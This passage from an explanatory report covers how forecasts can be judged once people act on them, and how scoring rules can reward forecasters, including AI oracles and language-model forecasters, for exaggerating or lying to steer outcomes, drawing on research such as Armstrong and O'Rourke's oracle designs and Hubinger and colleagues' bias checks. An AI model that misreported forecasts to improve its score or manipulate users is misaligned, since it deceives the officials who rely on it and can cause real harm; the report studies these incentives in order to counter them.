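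The JRC could easily test its defence by recording the class that analysts choose for each route and publishing it with the forecast range once the year is over. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with a simple guess that each year will be like the last. Secrecy needn't prevent this, since the Council declassified the Commission's proposal for the 2026 pool after about three months. Publishing the dates and places of major border operations would also help to show which errors came from the forecasting and which from the guards' actions.

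## How can a forecast be judged after someone has acted on it?

Suppose a ministry gets 100 alerts in a year, each for a district with a true 40% risk of fighting, and sends mediators to all of them. Mediation halves the risk, so fighting breaks out in about 20 districts instead of about 40. The 40% forecasts were right, but an auditor who compares the alerts with the outcomes would count about 80 false alarms and conclude that the forecasts were twice as high as they should have been.

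The auditor can't learn this from the outcomes alone, because there would also be about 20 outbreaks if the true risk were 20% and mediation did nothing, or if the risk were 10% and mediation doubled it. To choose between these explanations, she needs to know what happens in similar districts without mediators.

The ministry could find out by picking ten of the 100 districts at random and leaving them alone. It should then expect fighting in 4 of those 10 districts (40%) and in 18 of the other 90 (20%). On average, this would lead to two more outbreaks than acting in all 100.

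Ten districts are too few to show much, though. If fighting breaks out in four of them, the 95% confidence interval for the risk without mediation runs from 12% to 74%. There is about a one in six chance of two or fewer outbreaks among the ten, which would make mediation seem to do nothing or even do harm. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance, the ministry would need about 500 alerts, with 50 districts left alone. That would take five years and lead to ten extra outbreaks. Leaving half the districts alone would reduce the number of alerts needed to about 160, but would lead to 16 extra outbreaks.

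### Three questions that audits confuse

A single accuracy figure can't answer all of these questions:

- Was the risk estimate right?
- Did the intervention work?
- Did the forecast improve the choice of where to intervene?

The ten districts left alone help to check the risk estimate, and comparing them with the other 90 helps to show whether mediation worked. Neither check shows whether the ministry needed the forecast. Suppose experienced diplomats would have picked 100 districts with an average risk of 38%. Mediation there would have prevented 19 outbreaks, compared with 20 with the forecast. So the forecast could be right and the mediation effective, even though using the forecast prevented only one more outbreak than relying on the diplomats would have.

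An accurate forecast can lead to worse choices, because help doesn't always achieve the most where the risk is highest. If mediation cuts the risk from 40% to 35% in entrenched conflicts, but from 25% to 10% in newer ones, a ministry that ranks districts by risk will send its mediators to the entrenched conflicts, where they reduce the risk less.

### Forecasts that nobody acted on

Before using a model, an institution can run it silently, hiding the forecasts from anyone who might act on them and later comparing them with what happened. The PredPol test in Kent worked this way, since police did not patrol the predicted boxes. In the ministry's case, about 40 of 100 alerts in a silent run should be followed by outbreaks, which would let analysts estimate the risk at roughly 30% to 50%.

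A silent run measures the risk under existing practice, including any mediation that already takes place. It can't show whether extra mediation would work, and its results go out of date as conditions change. During the run, people who could have benefited from the forecasts get no help from them.

Once a model is in use, an auditor might score only the forecasts that officials ignored. This was reasonable for Plainfield, where police visited almost none of the predicted locations. It can mislead when officials act on some forecasts and ignore others, because they usually have reasons. Suppose half of the ministry's 100 districts really have a 60% risk and half have 20%. The model gives them all 40%, but local diplomats can often tell them apart and send mediators mainly to the dangerous ones:

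| True risk without mediators | Districts left alone | Expected outbreaks there | Districts with mediators | Expected outbreaks there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 45 | 13.5 |
| 20% | 45 | 9 | 5 | 0.5 |
| All | 50 | 12 (24%) | 50 | 14 (28%) |

An auditor who scored only the districts that received no mediation would put the average risk at 24% instead of 40%. If she then compared them with the mediated districts, mediation would seem to make fighting slightly more likely, even though it halved the risk in every district. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) likewise warn that patients who received a risk score but no treatment are not a substitute for a group chosen at random.

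If the diplomats recorded their assessments, the auditor could correct for them. The diplomats left alone one in ten of the dangerous districts, so each of those should count ten times, and nine in ten of the safer ones, so each of those should count 10/9 times. The weighted total is 30 + 10 = 40 outbreaks per 100 districts, which is correct. But the 30 comes from only five districts, so one more chance outbreak among them would raise the estimate to 50.

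This correction depends on two assumptions, which Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) set out in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. First, every kind of case must have some chance of getting the intervention and some chance of not getting it. This becomes harder to meet as a model gets more accurate, presumably because people follow it more consistently. Second, the records must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The auditor can't verify this from the data.

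Feng and colleagues simulated how well different checks would detect a decline in a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. A simple check that ignored the doctors' responses was the fastest to raise the alarm when risk rose for all patients, partly because the model had already looked worse as soon as doctors began acting on it. In other cases it was one of the slowest. Assigning follow-up appointments at random did not always help. It made changes easier to detect among patients who had follow-up, but harder among patients who did not, because fewer patients then went without it.

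### Withholding at random

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose that hospitals keep a *holdout set*, a random group of patients whose doctors don't see the model's risk scores. Analysts then retrain the model only on that group. Otherwise, when doctors act on a high score and the treatment works, the retrained model could score a dangerous condition as low risk.

Withholding a forecast is different from withholding an intervention. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) explains that patients in a holdout set can still have any treatment their doctor recommends. In the ministry's case, if officials who didn't see the forecasts still sent mediators to four of the ten districts, the expected number of outbreaks across all ten would be 3.2 instead of 4, a rate of 32%. Comparing this with the 20% rate in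 the other districts would show how much the forecasts helped. But the comparison would understate both the risk without intervention and the effect of mediation.

A larger holdout set makes the model more accurate but denies more people a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out the best size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 400,000 pregnancies between updates and used synthetic data because the original records weren't public. Total cases were lowest with a holdout set of about 10,000 women, or 2.6%. A second method gave a size of about 13,000, with almost the same number of cases.

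They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a well-chosen holdout set can make the harm from inaccurate scores grow more slowly than the population. With eight times as many patients, the harm would be about four times as large. If analysts never update the model, or update it without a holdout set, the harm grows at least in proportion to the number of patients. This result is much more useful to a health service than to a foreign ministry with 100 alerts a year.

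Random withholding also misleads if the places affect each other. Suppose 1,000 people a month cross each of two neighbouring stretches of border, and extra guards on one stretch lead 250 people to cross at the other instead. Crossings will be 40% lower on the guarded stretch than on its neighbour (750 against 1,250), although the total hasn't changed. To avoid this, researchers can randomise whole regions that are far enough apart not to affect each other. But there are fewer regions than stretches of border, so the result will be less precise.

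### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Institutions often act when a score crosses a threshold. If nothing else changes at the threshold, people just above and just below it should be nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes between them shows the effect of crossing it. Researchers call this a *regression discontinuity design*. It doesn't require random assignment, but by itself it measures the effect only for people near the threshold. It also fails if officials can adjust scores to move people across the threshold.

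Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that predicted whether students aged about 10 to 14 would finish high school on time. It labelled each student low, moderate or high risk, and schools were supposed to help the high-risk students first. The study covered about 215,000 students.

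The scores ranked students well. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, as did 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

The predicted chances of graduating were too pessimistic. White students with a score of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time, as did other students with a score of about 60%. Successful help could make a dropout warning look too pessimistic, but these gaps are far larger than any effect the study found. Because the scores underestimated White students' chances more, a school that helped the lowest scorers first would put White students ahead of others at equal risk.

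To measure whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 students whose scores fell just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. They estimated that a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). A five-point increase would be valuable, since it is about the gap between a school with a below-average graduation rate and one with a high rate, but the true effect could also be zero.

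The comparison doesn't show why the effect was so uncertain. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state did not prescribe what schools should do about a high score, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. Tutoring might have failed, or many students might never have received any. The comparison also measures the difference between the two labeled groups, so it would miss any benefit they shared.

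Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and local incomes. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, the graduation rate was 61% for the individual model and 68% for the school-level model. If help raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points in either group, using either model would lead to about 360 extra graduates in a typical year group of 65,000.

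This depends on help working equally well for both groups. The school-level model would also miss struggling students in good schools. Wisconsin is still a useful warning for police forces and ministries. Its scores ranked risk well, but their effect on graduation was uncertain, and a much simpler method might have directed help just as well. A city that already knows its most dangerous neighbourhoods, or a ministry that already knows which countries have just stopped fighting, could be in the same position.

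### Learning from past forecasts

An institution that never ran a trial may still have years of forecasts and outcomes on record. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) worked out when these records can show what a different forecast would have caused. They are in effect trying to estimate the response function for each kind of case.

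Their method trains a second model to predict the outcome from both the facts of a case and the forecast it received. But most models always give the same forecast for the same facts. If every district with high unemployment got a forecast of 60%, and every other district got 20%, nobody could separate the effect of unemployment from the effect of the forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, in general, no amount of such data is enough to recover the forecast's effect, but they found three exceptions.

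Some institutions add random noise to forecasts, for example to protect privacy. Similar cases then get different forecasts, and analysts can compare their outcomes to see what effect the forecasts had. They can do this only for forecasts that each kind of case had some chance of receiving. If a district's forecast varied only between 35% and 45%, analysts can't learn from the records what effect a forecast of 80% would have had.

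An analyst can sometimes isolate a forecast's effect when the model is more complex than the relationship it predicts. Suppose arrivals at a border equal 3x − 0.5 × forecast, where x is an index of food prices, and the forecast is x² + x. Arrivals then equal 2.5x − 0.5x². If the analyst knows that the direct effect of food prices on arrivals is linear, she can attribute the curved part to the forecast and recover the factor of −0.5. If the forecast had simply been x, arrivals would have been 2.5x, and she couldn't have separated the two effects. The method's weakness is that she has to know the true relationship is simpler than the model.

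A model might sort cases into "high risk" and "low risk". If the facts of the cases vary smoothly across the boundary between the two labels but outcomes jump there, the label probably caused the jump, as in the Wisconsin comparison. The estimate holds only near the boundary unless analysts assume that the label has the same effect whatever the facts of the case.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census data with simulated effects of forecasts added. The second model worked well when one of the conditions held. When none did, including the old forecasts made it worse at predicting the effects of a new model. They recommend changing models gradually, because conclusions about a very different model depend more on assumptions.

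Like Perdomo's theorem on calibration, these results assume that forecasts don't change the facts used to make later forecasts, so they apply poorly to policing. The method also requires institutions to keep their old forecasts, which they could easily start doing.

Analysts can also build a causal model of the interventions, recording who acted, when and why. Chislett and colleagues argue that no part of the health system yet keeps good enough records for this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, notes that monitoring based on causal reasoning works only if the data can identify the predictive model's effect. A police force or ministry that keeps no record of its patrols or missions can't meet that condition, even with better software.

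### Accurate and harmful

A model can become better at ranking people by harming them. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved this mathematically in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, with simulations and a hypothetical cancer clinic but no patient data. Because radiotherapy has side effects, the clinic wants to give it to fewer dying patients. It uses a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic stops treating the people it could help most.

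Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When the clinic gave everyone radiotherapy, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second survived for six months. When the clinic stops treating the second group, survival in that group falls to 30%. Out of every 100 patients, ten more now die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because withholding radiotherapy lowered survival in the group that the model had predicted would do worse.

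A successful warning can instead make a model look less accurate. Suppose half of a country's districts have a 40% risk of fighting and half have 10%, and mediators halve the risk in the more dangerous group. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups have become more alike. An auditor who withdrew the model because of its lower score would end a policy that worked.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in simple cases, an auditor can interpret the change in AUC if she knows whether the event is good or bad and whether everybody or nobody got the intervention before. If a warning prompts help that nobody received before, a fall in AUC suggests benefit and a rise suggests harm. Their proof covers only one yes-or-no characteristic and an earlier policy that treated everyone the same, so it is a poor guide for a city that already patrolled some streets more than others.

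Calibration can mislead in a similar way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated before and after people start using it, either it didn't change anyone's treatment or the change made no difference to outcomes. If the ministry's 40% forecasts still matched the outcomes after it sent mediators everywhere, the mediators would have achieved nothing. A forecaster who allows for the ministry's response could be calibrated afterwards, but those forecasts would not have matched the outcomes before the ministry acted.

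### Is it wrong to withhold help?

Some people will suffer if warnings about them are withheld at random. Chislett and colleagues think whether this is acceptable depends on what the warning is about. One of their examples is a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year. Doctors have many other sources of information and plenty of time, so going without the score probably does little harm. Their other example is an American model that checks hospital patients for sepsis every 15 minutes. A patient could die if a warning is missed, and they consider a holdout set unacceptable even with the patient's consent.

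Asking for volunteers would respect people's choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other people, so a model trained on them could predict less well for those who didn't volunteer. It would also be hard to get consent from a whole district at risk of war.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to withhold scores also does harm. If a model's errors grow because nobody can retrain it safely, everyone who relies on it is worse off. This argument is strongest when withholding a score does little harm to each person, and they accept that it fails where even one missing score would be intolerable.

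Doctors usually justify randomising patients in clinical trials by saying that nobody knows which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues concede that this argument doesn't work for a medical score that has already proved useful. Police forces and foreign ministries can make it more easily, because so few trials have shown that acting on their forecasts does any good.

Scarcity also weakens the objection. If the ministry has 90 teams of mediators for 100 equally dangerous districts, ten will go without help anyway, and choosing them by lottery does no extra harm. If some districts are more dangerous than others, a lottery does more harm than skipping the safest ones. Suppose the average risk is still 40%, but the ten safest districts have a risk of 20%. On average, the ministry would fail to prevent one outbreak if it skipped those ten and two if it skipped ten at random.

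In *Beyond Ads*, Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) discuss this trade-off for agencies that can inspect only a few sites, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency. An agency that only inspects where past data point to problems will miss new ones, while one that explores too much wastes inspections. They suggest learning from adaptive clinical trials, which assign fewer patients to a treatment as evidence against it builds up. This approach works best when results arrive quickly, so it would suit burglary patrols better than three-year forecasts of war.

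Another option is to introduce a system in stages and choose by lottery which areas get it first. Chislett and colleagues cite such a trial in Wales, where doctors' surgeries gained access at different times to a model of emergency admissions. Every area eventually gets the system, and few institutions could launch everywhere at once anyway. Researchers have to allow for other changes over the same period, and they lose the comparison group once the last area has joined.

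An institution could also randomise only near its threshold for acting, where it is least sure that acting is worthwhile. In Mueller and Rauh's conflict model, an intervention at the 4% threshold saves, on average, as much as it costs, so skipping it loses nothing overall. But the intervention cuts the risk only from 4% to 3% there, and detecting such a small change reliably would take more than 5,000 interventions and as many cases left alone. The result also wouldn't show how much mediators reduce the risk in a district where it is 40%.

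The ethics change when the intervention burdens the person it targets. A driver whom the US Border Patrol flags as suspicious loses nothing if a lottery spares him a roadside search, but then nobody learns what was in the car. A fair test of the flags would also require searching some drivers the agency had no reason to suspect.

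## Can a forecaster be rewarded for honesty when its forecasts have effects?

Institutions often choose forecasters by their accuracy. A ministry might renew the contract of whichever firm has the lowest Brier score, and developers train a forecasting model by adjusting it to improve its score. A well-designed score makes honesty the best strategy if forecasts have no effect on events. But if they do, a false forecast that makes a war more likely can score better than any honest one.

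### Why honesty normally pays

Suppose an event has probability q and a forecaster announces p. Let L(p, q) be the forecaster's average loss under some scoring rule, where lower is better. The rule is *proper* if, for every p and q:

L(q, q) ≤ L(p, q)

In other words, no false forecast does better on average than the true probability. The rule is *strictly proper* if every false forecast does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Its average loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to:

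L(p, q) = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the unpredictability of the event itself, which is largest when q is 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible. A forecaster who can't affect q can't change the second term, so the best strategy is to announce q, which makes the error zero.

This proof works only if q stays the same whatever the forecaster announces. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, listed this as an assumption in 1956. If q depends on the forecast, both terms change with p. The forecaster can then lower the total loss by making the event more predictable, even if this introduces some error.

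### An exaggeration that scores better

Suppose militias arm when they expect fighting, so that the probability of fighting in a district is 0.4 + 0.4p, where p is the published forecast:

| Forecast | Chance of fighting | Error | Unpredictability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

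The self-consistent forecast is 66.7%, but a forecast of 100% gets the best score, even though it overstates the risk by 20 points. It also raises the risk, so over 100 such districts, a forecaster who wanted the best score would cause about 13 more outbreaks than an honest one.

The score favours extreme outcomes, whether violent or peaceful. If the probability of fighting were 0.2 + 0.4p instead, the self-consistent forecast would be 33.3%, and the best-scoring one would be 0%. Fighting would then break out in 20% of districts rather than 33.3%. The false forecast would save lives, but a ministry that believed it would send no field hospitals.

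Forecasters have much less temptation to misreport when their forecasts prompt prevention. In the earlier example, where peacekeepers cut the risk from 70% to as low as 20% in proportion to the forecast, the self-consistent forecast is 46.7% and the best-scoring one is 47.5%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which only one forecast is self-consistent and a different forecast scores better. They also proved that if a smooth response function is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is at the edge of the range.

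In the militia example, raising the forecast from 66.7% to 67.7% adds only 0.00004 to the error term, because squaring a small error makes it much smaller. But it cuts the unpredictability term by 0.0013, nearly 40 times as much. Honesty is optimal only if a small change in the forecast leaves the event's unpredictability unchanged, as it does when the risk is exactly 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also found that, under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event can be wrong by at most half the response factor. The factor in the militia example is 0.4, so the 20-point exaggeration is the maximum. If governments and militias mostly ignore war forecasts, the factor might be 0.02, and the best-scoring forecast would be off by at most one point. The incentive to exaggerate grows as institutions start to rely on the forecasts.

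### Two outcomes and three

For yes-or-no events, an institution can use a different scoring rule to bring the best forecast as close to honesty as it likes, provided it knows an upper limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose penalties grow exponentially with the forecast. In the militia example, a rule of this kind designed to keep the error within one percentage point makes 68.3% the best forecast, and fighting then breaks out 67.3% of the time.

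But the penalties grow absurdly large as the true risk rises. If a given mistake costs the forecaster $1 when the true risk is 50%, it costs about $790 at 67% and nearly $9 million at 90%. At 10%, it costs practically nothing, so the forecaster would have almost no reason to study the quieter districts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a tight guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also constructs rules that discourage manipulation of yes-or-no forecasts, using a model in which the user can carry out audits.

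With three or more possible outcomes, such as peace, skirmishes and war, every proper scoring rule leaves some error in the worst case. When the response is weak, this error grows at least in proportion to the response's strength. Asking separate yes-or-no questions doesn't solve this if one forecaster answers them all, because the sum of the scores is itself a scoring rule for three outcomes.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear responses to forecasts of five outcomes, scored with the Brier score. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. A forecast that overstated one outcome by seven percentage points and understated another by seven would be off by about that much. Real responses may be weaker or stronger than these random ones.

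### Removing unpredictability from the score

Since the trouble comes from the second term of the Brier score, an institution could try to subtract it. It can't do so from a single case, because one outbreak doesn't reveal whether the risk was 60% or 90%. But it can estimate the term from a group of similar cases. Boeken and colleagues propose this score for n cases that all got the same forecast p, where s is the share in which the event happened:

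(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average, this score equals the squared error alone. Suppose 100 districts get a forecast of 100% and fighting breaks out in 80. The score is 0.038, close to the true squared error of 0.04. An honest forecaster's score would average zero, so exaggerating no longer gives a better score. Boeken and colleagues have a similar method for outcomes that are quantities, such as the number of arrivals at a border.

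The method needs groups of similar cases. A ministry could perhaps find 100 comparable districts, but Frontex has only a few major routes. The ministry should also choose the groups itself. If it grouped districts by forecast, a forecaster could give every district the same average risk and get an excellent score without telling dangerous places from safe ones.

### Asking what each action would do

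Another approach is to ask for two conditional forecasts, the risk of fighting if peacekeepers are sent and the risk if they aren't. This can make a correct answer possible where there was none. In the earlier example, where the ministry sent peacekeepers to a district only if the forecast exceeded 50%, no single forecast could match the risk that resulted from it. The conditional forecasts, 20% with peacekeepers and 70% without, are correct whatever the ministry does.

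Conditional forecasts work this way only if the forecast affects the event solely through the listed actions. If militias also read the forecast and arm, the risk under each action can depend on what the forecaster said. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecast can affect the event in some other way, and nothing more is known about that effect, a correct forecast may not exist. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. "Send peacekeepers" doesn't specify how many to send or where, and a forecaster could still influence those choices.

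Even with a complete list, the forecaster has a new reason to lie, as Tuomas Sandholm and Abraham Othman pointed out in 2010. Suppose peacekeepers would cut a district's risk from 90% to 50%. If the forecaster says so, the ministry sends them, and the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.25. If it falsely says that the risk with peacekeepers is 95%, the ministry keeps them at home, so nobody tests the false forecast. The forecaster's average score improves to 0.09, because its 90% forecast for the risk without peacekeepers is correct. Over 100 such districts, the lie leads to 40 more outbreaks.

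The same thing can happen when several experts bid to improve a forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. An expert knows that the current forecast for solar is too optimistic but has nothing to add about wind. An honest correction would make the company choose wind, and the expert would earn nothing. If the expert also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar and the expert is rewarded for correcting the solar forecast.

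### Taking every action sometimes

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues found a way to remove this incentive. The decision maker takes every action with some known probability, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. Unlikely actions then count for more, which exactly offsets how rarely they are taken. The forecaster's expected score becomes the sum of the ordinary expected scores for all the actions, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice.

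Suppose the ministry follows the forecast in 95% of districts and does the opposite in the other 5%, chosen by lottery. It multiplies the score by 20 in that 5%. In the peacekeeper example, an honest forecaster's expected total is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Lying about peacekeepers raises the total to 0.54, because the ministry now sometimes tests the false claim.

With an honest forecaster, the lottery leaves five districts in every 100 without peacekeepers and leads to about two more outbreaks, far fewer than the 40 the lie would have caused. The lottery would also provide the random comparison an auditor needs.

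Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring method can strictly reward honesty about every action unless every action has some chance of being taken. Making an action rarer raises the possible payout without limit, because the score is multiplied by 100 for an action with a 1% chance and by 1,000 for one with a 0.1% chance. Some actions, such as invading a neighbour, are also too terrible for a ministry to take even once in 1,000 decisions to keep its forecasters honest.

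### Paying for the result

If the ministry mainly wants good decisions, it could ask for a recommendation and pay according to the outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, compare this to giving an adviser shares in a company. The adviser earns more when the company does well, so the adviser has a reason to recommend the best action. The ministry also doesn't have to take a bad action at random.

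Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a payment can strictly reward honesty about the expected value of the recommended action, but not about the probabilities behind it. A ministry might therefore learn that mediation is the best choice without learning the probabilities it needs to plan how many field hospitals to set up.

Boeken and colleagues show that the ministry can add a small bonus for accuracy if it knows that the actions differ in value by more than some minimum. Suppose it pays the forecaster 1 for peace and 0 for fighting, plus an accuracy bonus of up to 0.3. In the example above, peacekeepers raise the chance of peace from 10% to 50%, which adds 0.4 to the forecaster's expected payment for peace. The bonus is too small to make up for losing that, so the forecaster recommends peacekeepers and honestly reports the 50% chance.

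This requires the ministry to put a number on everything it cares about. It also requires a measure of success that the forecast can't distort. A police force that paid its supplier for a fall in *recorded* crime would reward forecasts that sent officers to places where they discovered no crime. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that if there are several advisers, none should be able to bet against the project. A ministry that took advice on mediation from a firm that sells weapons would be allowing something similar.

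### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. They worry that a very capable one might manipulate its users through its answers. In their design, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the event, compares it with the hidden answer and scores the oracle. When people read the answer, the oracle gets no score.

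The highest-scoring answer is therefore the best prediction of what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the incentive to manipulate disappears because what happens when people act on the answer does not affect the score.

This is very useful to a ministry because it estimates something close to the risk without intervention. But the published forecast may not come true. Suppose the risk in the militia example is 40% when nobody reads a forecast. If the oracle's forecast of 40% is published, the militias read it and arm, which raises the risk to 56%. Armstrong and O'Rourke saw the same effect when they trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, which rose with the published prediction. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

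The oracle can also answer only questions that somebody will settle even when its answer is hidden. It can't learn whether a treatment works unless doctors test the treatment anyway. Similarly, if a ministry sends mediators only after a warning, it couldn't learn from hidden forecasts what mediators achieve. The ministry also mustn't respond to a hidden answer by asking another oracle, because the first answer would then predict a world in which people had read the second. A foreign ministry would find it hard to avoid other forecasts, since VIEWS publishes its forecasts every month.

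Hiding forecasts means withholding real warnings, and it provides little data. If a ministry makes forecasts for 200 districts a month and hides 5% of the forecasts, it can score only ten a month. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides forecasts only inside the system's planning model. The ministry then doesn't have to withhold warnings, but the accuracy of the forecasts depends on how well the system models a world without those warnings.

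Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This might prevent elaborate persuasion, but it wouldn't stop the exaggeration in the militia example, which requires only the answer "certain".

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes the incentive to manipulate by scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's score is its ordinary score minus the average of the others' ordinary scores. If one forecaster makes the event more predictable, every forecaster's ordinary score improves by the same amount and the improvement cancels out, so a forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than the others.

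In the peacekeeper example, suppose one forecaster falsely says that the risk with peacekeepers is 95%, while the other honestly says 50%. In Hudson's simplest version, the ministry believes the more favourable forecast for each action, so it sends the peacekeepers. The liar's Brier score is then 0.20 worse than the honest forecaster's. If both lie, either can gain by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own answers, the ministry takes the action it would most prefer, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. The ministry doesn't have to take any action at random. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of competition can guarantee this result.

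Competition also works in the militia example, which has no conditional forecasts. If the ministry publishes the average of two forecasts and pays each forecaster for beating the other, each does best by forecasting 66.7%, whatever the other forecasts.

Hudson's proof assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters have different sources and make different mistakes, and Hudson leaves that case to future work. Believing the more favourable forecast is also risky if one forecaster is too optimistic. With two forecasters, the ministry can use the average of their forecasts instead and keep the guarantee.

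Hudson shows that a decision maker can handle a long list of actions by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half is better. Choosing among 1,024 possible missions would take ten comparisons.

### Training that ignores the forecast's effects

Ordinary retraining doesn't reward a model for steering, because it only fits the model to the latest outcomes. In the militia example, it would move the forecasts steadily towards the honest forecast of 66.7%. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods like this, which lead to honest forecasts without favouring predictable outcomes. They find that a prediction market also gets close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader is too small to move the price much.

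This is the easiest remedy to apply, and many institutions already use it without thinking of it as one. But it removes the incentive only from the training step. Hudson lists several ways a model might still steer outcomes. For example, it might learn to compare possible forecasts by the score each would get, or it might learn from historical data to seek accuracy and keep doing so once its forecasts have effects.

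Selection is the most familiar of these routes. Suppose a ministry tries two firms in separate but similar groups of districts and keeps the one with the better (lower) Brier score. In the militia example, the firm that always forecasts 100% scores 0.200 and the honest one scores 0.222. After 1,500 forecasts each, the exaggerating firm would be ahead about 98% of the time. The ministry can therefore end up with the more harmful firm even if neither firm intended any manipulation.

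### When several forecasts would come true

Honesty doesn't settle what to forecast if more than one forecast is self-consistent. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company's staff come to worry that its prediction machine will favour self-fulfilling prophecies. In a numerical example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true.

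The method of scoring or training determines which forecast readers get. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% are equally good, since each has a loss of 0.09. But a forecaster free to exaggerate does best by saying 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely and has a loss of 0.054. Ordinary retraining isn't biased towards a run, but it can still cause one by accident. It lowers a first forecast of 59% to 10%, but raises one of 61% to 90%. Subtracting unpredictability from the score makes all three self-consistent forecasts equally good. The exponential rule favours the highest of them, though an institution could reverse it to favour the lowest.

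Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, suggest a way to check an AI model for this kind of bias. Developers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, and ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then ask again, saying that they will ignore the answer. If the model tends to predict simple experiments only in the first case, that would suggest a bias towards predictions that are easy to fulfil. A ministry could try the same with forecasts of fighting, but a difference between the answers wouldn't be enough to show bias, because an honest forecast should also change if people are going to act on it.

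Choosing between a calm bank and a failed one is a policy decision that can't be made from an accuracy score. Sometimes a government can rule out the bad outcome. Deposit insurance does this for many banks, because depositors who expect their money back have little reason to join a run.

### What a police force or a ministry could use

A police force can easily vary its actions at random because it makes many small decisions. It could ask for two forecasts of reported burglaries for each box on the map, one with a patrol and one without, and skip patrols in a tenth of the recommended boxes, chosen by lottery. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, skipping a tenth of the algorithm's boxes for 117 days would have affected boxes with about five crimes in total. But each of those crimes would count ten times in scoring the forecasts, so the force would need several years of data to judge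 a supplier fairly.

Foreign ministries make fewer but more serious decisions, so competition probably suits them better. A ministry can get much of the benefit by having two firms forecast the same districts and paying them based on the difference between their scores. The exaggerating firm that won when the firms had separate districts would now lose. The ministry would have to pay a second fee, and it would still need another measure to know whether both firms were bad.

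These methods remove only the incentives that come from the score. A border agency whose budget rises when it forecasts more arrivals still has a reason to exaggerate.

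## Do AI forecasters steer outcomes, and which institutions listen to them?

PredPol and VIEWS each forecast one kind of event. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can forecast almost anything an official asks about. In 2026 the best forecasting systems built on them became about as accurate as the best human forecasters. There is much less public evidence that governments rely on language models for forecasts. Experiments have shown that some training methods can teach an AI system to steer outcomes, but only in small simulations, not in real government settings.

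### How accurate they are

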